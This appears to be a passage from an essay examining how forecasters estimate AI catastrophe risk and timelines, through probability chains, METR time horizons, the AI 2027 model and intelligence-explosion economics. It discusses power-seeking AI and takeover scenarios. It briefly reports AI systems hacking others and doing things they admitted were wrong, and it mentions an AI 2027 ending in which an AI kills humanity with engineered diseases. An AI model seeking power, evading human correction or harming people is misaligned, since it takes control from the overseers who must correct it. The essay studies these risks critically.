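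Another problem is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list of steps usually produces a lower risk figure. Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme called Doom Debates, has compiled a list of eleven claims that people use to reject the case for doom, and a longer version with 83. Suppose someone gives each claim only a 5 per cent chance of being true, treats the claims as independent, and assumes that any one of them would be enough to save us. With eleven claims the probability of doom is 57 per cent, and with 83 it is 1.4 per cent. Many of the 83 are reasons for believing one of the eleven, so nobody should count them separately, but a long list makes this easy to forget.

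A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates that he didn't need Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the convention. Carlsmith agrees that his total is a lower bound. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of his three properties might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power.

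Carlsmith tried to check for these biases by compressing the argument into three premises, and again got about 5 per cent. This is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in six premises. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that refusing to split a claim has a drawback too, because it can hide how many things must all happen for the claim to be true. The blogger Jeff Kaufman defends the method similarly in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, after Yudkowsky attacked his step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman had wanted it to work and had fixed in advance the probability at which he would sign up. He argues that going through the steps protects people from the usual optimism about plans, and notes that Yudkowsky's case against the method rests on two examples,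 Silver's forecast and Kaufman's own estimate.

Some further evidence of the bias comes from a group of superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in tournaments on short-range questions, who later assessed Carlsmith's premises. They gave the fifth premise a probability of 5 per cent. Their median answers to all six multiply to roughly 0.2 per cent, but their overall probability for the same scenario was 1 per cent. Part of this gap could arise without any bias, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each person's own product. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that such chains systematically underestimate the probability of AI takeover, though its author was only about 75 per cent confident of being largely right.

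The bias can also favour pessimists, because a forecaster can break survival into steps instead. Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right. If it requires six, and each has a 70 per cent chance, humanity has a 12 per cent chance of surviving and an 88 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who gave 70 per cent to each of six steps towards catastrophe would put the chance of catastrophe at 12 per cent. So part of the disagreement comes from which outcome people think requires many steps.

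### Whether each step is conceded too easily

The opposite objection is that a chain makes catastrophe look too likely, because a detailed story is persuasive. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group to estimate the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

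Multiplying is supposed to correct this, since each added detail lowers the total. But it can't help if the story has already made every step sound plausible. Carlsmith worried about this in his own argument, writing that it felt like "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions are generally wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were his friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being concerned about it.

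His argument depends on what philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computers and freedom from interference. An AI with almost any goal would therefore have a reason to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. The claim that AI systems will try to take power from everyone is much stronger than the claim that power is useful for most goals.

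If Thorstad is right, the third and fourth premises should have lower probabilities. Halving both would reduce the overall risk to 1.3 per cent. But Carlsmith never claimed to have proved either premise, and a probability of 40 per cent already means a premise is more likely false than true. Thorstad's criticism is a bigger problem for forecasters like Soares, who need 95 per cent at such steps.

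### Averaging over uncertain steps

A forecaster who can't choose between 20 and 60 per cent for a step might use the whole range. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay written for a prize in 2022, did this by surveying people interested in AI safety about steps much like Carlsmith's. It then mixed their answers, so that one artificial forecast might combine an optimist's figure for one step with a pessimist's for the next. In about a third of the resulting forecasts, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was below 1 per cent, and in about 8 per cent it was above 35 per cent. Chains tend to produce this lopsided pattern because a single low probability makes the product small, so the product is large only when every probability is high.

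The essay's headline figure, 1.6 per cent, was the geometric mean of the results. The arithmetic mean was about 9.7 per cent, six times as high.

A simple case shows why averages differ so much. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that we live in a safe world, where the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance that we live in a dangerous one, where it is 30 per cent.

- The median is 0.1 per cent, because the safe world has more than half the probability.
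- The geometric mean, calculated from the odds, is (1/999)^0.6 × (3/7)^0.4, or odds of about 1 to 88, which is 1.1 per cent.
- The arithmetic mean is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 30%, or 12 per cent.

A hundred urns can stand in for the worlds. In sixty of them, one ball in a thousand is red, and in the other forty, three hundred in a thousand are. A ball drawn from a random urn will be red 12 per cent of the time, which is the arithmetic mean. A bookmaker who used the geometric mean and sold tickets for 1.1 pence, each paying a pound on red, would lose about 11 pence per ticket on average. A reader made this objection to the essay using a pair of biased coins, and argued that anyone deciding what to bet, or how much to spend on prevention, needs the arithmetic mean.

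For that purpose the reader was right. The essayist replied that the preference for the geometric mean was a weak one and that any single average leaves out too much. If most of the danger lies in a minority of possible worlds, finding out which kind we are in may be very valuable. The reader answered that the same risk can be split in many ways. A 10 per cent risk could be an even chance of 1 or 19 per cent, or a one in ten chance of near-certain disaster and otherwise almost no risk. Which split is useful depends on what people can still change. The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining different people's forecasts, which is a separate problem for surveys.

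Using ranges does not in itself lower the bettor's figure. If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, so multiplying the means was already correct. If the steps tend to be high or low together, multiplying the means gives too low a figure. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and each of two steps has a 90 per cent chance in one world and a 10 per cent chance in the other. Each step averages 50 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent. The correct answer is the average of 81 and 1 per cent, which is 41 per cent.

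### How one forecaster went from 3.38 to 17.42 per cent

Liam Robins, who was studying mathematics at George Washington University in 2025, has published his chain more than once, so readers can see why his total changed. He assigns a probability to each of Shapira's eleven claims. He posted his first total on 12 June 2025 in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), and within two weeks he had revised it to 3.38 per cent. That July, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, he went from 3 to 8 per cent during one conversation with Shapira. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) raised the total again in August 2026.

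Three of his inputs changed between the 3.38 per cent version and the latest one. The last column gives the result of the chain after each change in turn, starting from 37.5 per cent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks.)

| Claim | 2025 | 2026 | His evidence | Chain result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% | much better AI agents, breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science | 42.0% |
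| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% | capable AI systems hacked others and did things they admitted were wrong | 46.9% |
| People will spot a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 30% | dangerous incidents came early, and developers and officials responded | 42.2% |

The past year's incidents led Robins to change two of his inputs. He became less hopeful that a clever AI would be a good one, though he called this evidence fairly weak, and more hopeful that people would get some warning. The two changes almost cancel out. He did not change his other inputs, including the 1 per cent chance he gives that a hostile superintelligence would spare us, an idea he has never found plausible.

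About 33 of the 42.2 percentage points come from an AI taking over against people's wishes. The other 9 come from scenarios where superintelligence doesn't attack anyone but the future still goes badly, for instance through a war between rival systems.

These changes to the steps explain little of the rise from 3.38 to 17.42 per cent, because neither figure is the result of the chain. In 2025 Robins got 3.38 by multiplying his 37.5 per cent by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials did not seem worried. He called these numbers Bayes factors, but he multiplied the probability by them, although Bayes' rule applies them to the odds. Applying them to the odds would have given 5.1 per cent.

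In 2026 he dropped the first and third adjustments. He decided that most failed prophets had known little about the fields they warned of, so they were the wrong reference class for AI researchers. He also called his earlier trust in developers and officials "incredibly politically naive", and cited a statement that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed in July, asking the US government to help pace AI development. (A reader who identified himself or herself as a government official had advised him to drop that adjustment a year earlier.) He kept the superforecasters but now combined their 0.88 per cent with his own result by a weighted average:

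0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins's old method would have given 3.8 per cent with the new steps, while his new method would have given 15.5 per cent with the old steps. Most of the rise therefore comes from the change in how he treats other people's opinions, as he says.

He describes the 60 per cent weight as largely arbitrary. A weight of 80 per cent on the superforecasters would have given 9.1 per cent. He also mentions averaging on a logarithmic scale, which gives 4.9 per cent with the same 60 per cent weight. The two figures he averaged don't measure quite the same thing. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while his own total could include a lasting tyranny that kills far fewer people.

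The decimals in 17.42 per cent help readers check his arithmetic and work out which assumptions moved the total, but they don't show how precisely he knows the risk. He reports wide error bars in both directions. Raising the chance that people can solve the alignment of superintelligence from 20 to 25 per cent would alone lower the total to 16.8 per cent. The error bars may still be too narrow if they allow only for wrong inputs, because the list of claims could itself be a poor model of what will happen.

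## How the choice of curve drives a trend forecast

Robins's 5 per cent probability that AGI won't arrive by 2040 is a forecast about a date, and a chain of steps can't supply a date by itself. Forecasters who get their dates by extending a trend have to decide what sort of curve it follows, and they often can't determine this from their data.

### Curves that start out alike

An exponential curve always takes the same time to double. If a quantity starts at H₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it is

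H = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

An S-shaped or logistic curve looks almost exponential at first. It grows fastest halfway up, at its inflection point, and then levels off towards a ceiling. If L is the ceiling, m the date of the inflection point and k the steepness, the formula is

H = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Endlessly many curves do this. On one simple version, every doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed share α, which gives

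H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so H becomes infinite when the first bracket shrinks to zero, after T/α years.

The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and first double after about a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and each doubling on the superexponential curve takes 2 per cent less time than the one before.

| Year | S-shaped | Exponential | Superexponential |
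|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 396 |
| 12 | 804 | 4,096 | about 12,300 |
| 20 | 999 | about 1 million | about 41 million |

After four years the values differ by only about 10 per cent, which a small measurement error could hide. After twelve years the largest is fifteen times the smallest. A forecaster with only the first four years of data would need a reason beyond the data to choose a curve, such as knowing what might impose a ceiling.

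### The formula that reached infinity in November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in Science with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population over about 2,000 years and fitted this formula, in which t is the calendar year:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

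The bracket reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. The paper predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

The paper supported its formula with a theory of population growth as well as a fit to historical estimates. Biologists had found that fruit flies in milk bottles follow an S-curve, because crowding slows their growth. The paper argued that people differ because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might improve its living conditions and grow faster still. The formula matched the historical estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent. According to the paper, Elizabeth I could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30, and the paper's own prediction was accurate to within about ten.

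| Date | Formula | Actual population (UN estimates, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| October 2026 | about 2,100 billion | 8.3 billion |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up in Science, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula predicted population better than most demographers did. The population began to fall behind the formula's prediction in about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

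The trend had broken much earlier. UA.News also quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, soon after the paper appeared. By the late 1970s the formula required growth of about 2 per cent a year and rising, while the real rate was about 1.8 per cent and falling. The population had been ahead of the forecast, so it took another fifteen years to fall behind. Checking the growth rate would have shown the forecast failing long before checking the number of people did.

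The forecast was based on a misunderstanding of what was driving the growth. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) ("The end of the world in two weeks?") explains that the population grew because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not simply because people had decided to have more babies. Families then chose to have fewer children, especially as they moved to cities and got access to contraception. The UN now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

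Von Foerster's forecast applied only if population kept growing as it had for two millennia, and some readers took it as a joke about overpopulation fears. The paper also recommended cutting the birth rate by about half. The rate has since fallen by slightly more than that, although nothing suggests that the paper caused the decline.

The 2026 doomsday date depended on an arbitrary choice among curves that fit the data well. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* offers a tool for adjusting the formula and finds that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well. A sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit to growth and gets a reasonable fit with no doomsday.

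### How METR measures time horizons

Most current trend forecasts about AI use the time horizon, a measure from the research non-profit METR. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR obtains it.

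1. METR has 228 software tasks, each with instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean. For 29 per cent of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure.
3. The AI model attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
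4. METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which success is 50 per cent.

The formula for the curve, where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

If a model's odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, and it has even odds on a one-hour task, it will succeed at 20 per cent of four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of fifteen-minute tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. This rate of halving is an assumption, and real models differ. GPT-4's 50 per cent horizon is about four minutes.

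METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates. The dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method doesn't force the plot to be exponential. METR found in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), METR predicted from this trend that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

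The curve in the fourth step is a choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, calls it a convenient form that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning fails on harder problems. Another formula, in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs, produced almost the same ranking of models and similar horizons. The choice of curve therefore seems to matter fairly little for 50 per cent horizons.

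A more serious problem is that equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the METR method they used as a baseline. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but if they are right, some of the apparent progress came as models passed through a range of task lengths where longer tasks were hardly any harder.

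### From 16 hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings away. How long it takes to reach a one-month horizon depends on which past growth rate a forecaster expects to continue.

| Doubling time | Wait for a 50% horizon of one month | Wait for an 80% horizon of one month |
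|---|---|---|
| 207 days, roughly the trend since 2019 | 23 months | 37 months |
| 4 months, a faster recent pace | 14 months | 22 months |
| 89 days, METR's January 2026 figure for progress since 2024 | 10 months | 16 months |

The last column assumes that the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter as long as the other, which adds two doublings. All six forecasts use an exponential curve and the same starting point, but their dates range from early 2027 to mid-2029.

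The starting point is also uncertain. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in a test, the test can't show at what task length the model would fail half the time.

METR's tasks also differ from real work. The people who set the human times often didn't know the code, and on issues from METR's own software, such people took 5 to 18 times longer than people who knew it. At that rate, a "two-hour" task might take someone who knows the code between 7 and 24 minutes. An AI can also check its progress during the tests, which it may not be able to do on an employer's project. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR designed, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times.

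In 2025 the AI forecaster Nikola Jurkovic used METR's comparison of its tidier and messier tasks to estimate that performance on the messier ones lagged by about 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer ones. A constant lag would delay every forecast date by the same amount without changing the doubling time. If the lag grows as tasks get longer, progress at work could be much slower than the exponential trend on the test.

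Scott Alexander allows for such doubts in *My AI Opinions*. He thinks the exponential trend in METR's time horizons would bring AI to human level fairly soon. Even so, he gives only a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 per cent chance by 2034 and a 75 per cent chance by 2045. He writes that progress could beat the trend if AI speeds up its own development, or fall behind it if computing power runs short around 2028 or AI can't learn continuously on the job.

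### An S-curve through METR's data

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR had considered an S-curve and placed its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to data for 15 leading models released from 2019 to November 2025, and estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

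By Ge and colleagues' measure, the S-curve fitted far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they fitted the S-curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizons. Squared errors in minutes depend mostly on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes adds a hundred times as much to the total as missing a 4-minute horizon by two, even though the second error is proportionally larger. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested each curve on the data used to fit it.

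Later models have exceeded this ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point, so any model released after that should be above the halfway mark. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point, and METR later estimated its horizon at about three and a half hours. The ceiling should therefore be no higher than about seven hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is more than twice that.

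Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches models to work through a problem in steps before answering. They date the first inflection point to November 2024 and the second to June 2026. They also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as one component after another reaches its limit, and then flattens. On this view, exponential progress has been a series of breakthroughs, each taking over as the previous one reached its limit.

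This model and METR's exponential give similar values until about July 2026 and then separate. METR's chart stops in May, so we can't yet use it to tell which fits better. Which is right depends on whether AI developers will find something else as useful as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues say that we can judge this only from knowledge of the field. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their model as an alternative.

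### The timeline model behind AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. None of the writers thought 2027 was the median date, but they considered it plausible and published a model to show why.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer. Their simpler method starts from an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that growth would be exponential, 45 per cent that it would be superexponential and 10 per cent that it would slow down. Jurkovic's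 figures were 50, 40 and 10. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tests resembled real work, but he raised this to ten years on METR's tests to allow for the gap between them and real work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. The table shows how long after March 2025 AI would reach each central estimate, leaving out the model's adjustments for cost and for AI speeding up AI research.

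| Horizon needed | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

On the exponential curve, their disagreement about the horizon makes a difference of 28 months. On the superexponential curve it makes a difference of 8 months, because the later doublings take so little time. If the first doubling takes a time T, all of them together take

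T + 0.9T + 0.81T + 0.729T + … = 10T

Ten times 4.5 months is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. Von Foerster's formula has the same mathematical form, but each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings together take about twice as long as the first.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected that this date does not depend on how good AI is today. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The full model still gave mid-2026 as the likeliest date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

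Lifland and colleagues (2025) give a reasonable answer to the nanosecond test in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They say that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the curve ties the speed of doubling to how capable AI already is. By this rule, AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling, and its horizon would become infinite in about 163 years.

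But the date still depends heavily on the assumed 10 per cent. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the last, the curve would reach infinity in 90 months, and at 15 per cent it would take only 30. titotal pointed out that the original model allowed for uncertainty about the doubling time but not about this percentage. A graph on the *AI 2027* website gave it as 15 per cent.

### Whether horizons should grow ever faster

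Lifland and colleagues think they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45 per cent chance. Their main argument also appears in METR's report. If an AI can do at least 80 per cent of the tasks that human experts can do, however long they are, its 80 per cent horizon is infinite by definition. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if people ever build such an AI, growth must become superexponential before then.

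This argument doesn't establish when the bend begins. Lifland and colleagues concede that horizons could grow exponentially until shortly before such an AI arrives, though they expect the acceleration to show earlier. They also argue that long tasks all need similar skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so AI that gets better at some long tasks should get better at most of them. titotal replies that AI learns from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. Neither side has measured how well AI performs on year-long tasks.

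Lifland tried to check the 10 per cent figure against his intuition by estimating how much easier doublings become at longer horizons, without first working out what his answers implied. His estimates implied a reduction of about 7 per cent per doubling when he compared hours with weeks, and about 30 per cent when he compared weeks with years. So even his intuitions didn't fit a curve with a constant reduction very well.

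*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) stresses that growth can also be superexponential without becoming infinite on a particular date. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The doublings become arbitrarily short, but the total time they take, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … years, has no upper limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. The paper adds that METR's horizons could go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing the same. An AI with an infinite horizon would match people at long tasks, but it need not be infinitely capable at anything.

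The historical data can't distinguish these cases. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well. One curve gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months in that year. Lifland and colleagues agree that many curves fit the data and that the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 is not strong evidence of superexponential growth. METR had warned in its report that the speedup might be "a one-time boost from picking low-hanging fruit".

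Lifland and Jurkovic's second, more complicated method began by estimating when AI would reach the level of the best humans on RE-Bench. To do this, they fitted a logistic curve, a type of S-curve, to past scores. An S-curve's ceiling is almost impossible to infer before growth has clearly slowed, so they assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, above the 1.5 they expected from the best humans. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI had already nearly reached its maximum score, which he didn't believe either. For the simulation, the forecasters entered their own estimates of the date, which differed considerably from the fitted curve's.

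### Testing the model against the past and the present

A forecaster can also run a curve backwards to see whether it matches what has already happened. Von Foerster's formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, and his paper treated this as an amusing limit of the theory. titotal found that the superexponential curve in *Timelines Forecast* fit METR's earlier data badly when the speed-up of research was included.

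Lifland and colleagues traced most of this to a programming error that exaggerated how much AI was speeding up research. Once they corrected it, the superexponential curve fitted the past much better and the exponential one worse. They call this luck because they had not run the test before publishing. They still give such tests limited weight, because the data are few and noisy and the trend could change. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* likewise argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That seems right for the earliest and weakest models, whose horizons are only seconds long. But the past few years are the only available test of a curve meant to describe how progress accelerates.

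In their first attempts to check *AI 2027*'s forecast against new results, Alexander and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo plotted a newly released AI model on a graph of the prediction and presented it as weak evidence in the forecast's favour. titotal discovered that the curve on the graph did not come from the forecasting model. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, and after comparing it with actual simulations he agreed that it wasn't representative.

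The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding mistakes. Fixing the programming error alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. With all the corrections and improvements, Lifland's median from the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. Lifland and colleagues regard revisions of this size as normal in a young field, and argue that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone.

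Their estimate of the doubling time has also been unstable. By December 2025 they had lengthened it from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6, and a month later METR put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

Lifland had always combined the model's output with his own judgment. In April 2025, his two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but his overall forecast was 2030 because he also considered influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who saw the same material, gave a combined median of 2033, with a range from 2027 to beyond 2050.

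## From faster AI progress to catastrophe

The timeline models behind *AI 2027* stop when AI can do the work of the best programmers, and nobody has died by then. The story itself goes further. In one of its two endings, which the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with engineered diseases, because people are in its way. To get from the programmer to the diseases, a forecaster has to add at least four claims:

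- AI speeds up AI research.
- The speed-up feeds on itself, so progress keeps accelerating without extra people or computers.
- The resulting systems pursue ends that harm people.
- People can't notice and correct this in time.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that evidence for one step of such a story is not evidence for the rest. Time horizons, for example, are mainly relevant to the first step.

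### How AI research could feed on itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, so that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) that an explosion need not follow, because new ideas may become harder to find.

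A simple model shows how these two forces compete. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of computer chips stays the same, so all progress comes from better software. Software quality doubles when the same ability requires half the computing power. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI doing the research has also become twice as productive, since twice as many copies can run on the same chips. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

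2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research effort as the last, but the researchers work twice as fast, so it takes 11 per cent less time. If r is 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.38 times as much effort and takes 19 per cent more time. If r is exactly 1, the effort needed and the speed of research both double, so each doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

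Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a halving about every nine months. The table gives the time for ten doublings in efficiency, or a roughly thousandfold improvement, if full automation cuts the first doubling to three months (an invented figure).

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
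|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183% longer | about 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 8 months |

Above 1, the model reaches infinity on a particular date, a flaw it shares with von Foerster's population formula. Real software must have some limit, so growth would have to slow eventually, but nobody knows at what point.

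Nobody has measured r for fully automated research either, because such research doesn't exist yet. Researchers estimate r from records of human research instead. Ege Erdil and colleagues found in 2024 that it was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought put r for AI software between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of about 1.2. The ends of that range are the lowest and highest values in the table, so it covers outcomes from an explosion within a year to no explosion at all.

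A shortage of computing power makes an explosion less likely, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. Suppose doubling software quality multiplies the pace of research by only 2^a, where a is 1 if chips are no obstacle and 0 if research cannot speed up without more of them. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2 and a at 0.5, each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the one before. At that value of a, progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 2.

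It is unclear how much a shortage of chips would hold research back. Better software lets experiments use less computing power, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to settle the question in 2025 with data from four AI developers. Extra research labour could make up for a lack of computing power in one version of their model, but not in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If AI made the economy richer, more money could also go to chips, though chip factories take years to build.

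### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in a form that is easier to check against data. They ask how much a 1 per cent improvement in AI software raises the amount researchers improve it each month. Some of the effect comes from having a better starting point, and some from having AI that is a better researcher. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects add up to more than 1 per cent. In the simple model with r at 1.2, the better starting point contributes about 0.17 per cent and the better AI about 1 per cent. If a shortage of chips halves the contribution of better AI, the total falls to 0.67 per cent and the acceleration dies out.

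Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate for 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many AI tests. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over ten points, a gain of 9 per cent a point would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15 per cent.

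So the loop was probably not self-sustaining in September 2026, although the gain per point had been rising and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that the loop could cross the threshold soon. The 9 per cent figure is also only as accurate as the engineers' reports. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people may still be bad at judging how much they help.

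Fast progress doesn't show that AI self-improvement is self-sustaining, because the progress could come from spending more on chips and staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and derives a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. An epidemic can have a reproduction number above 1 while there are still few cases, and AI research could likewise pass the threshold before anybody sees it accelerate.

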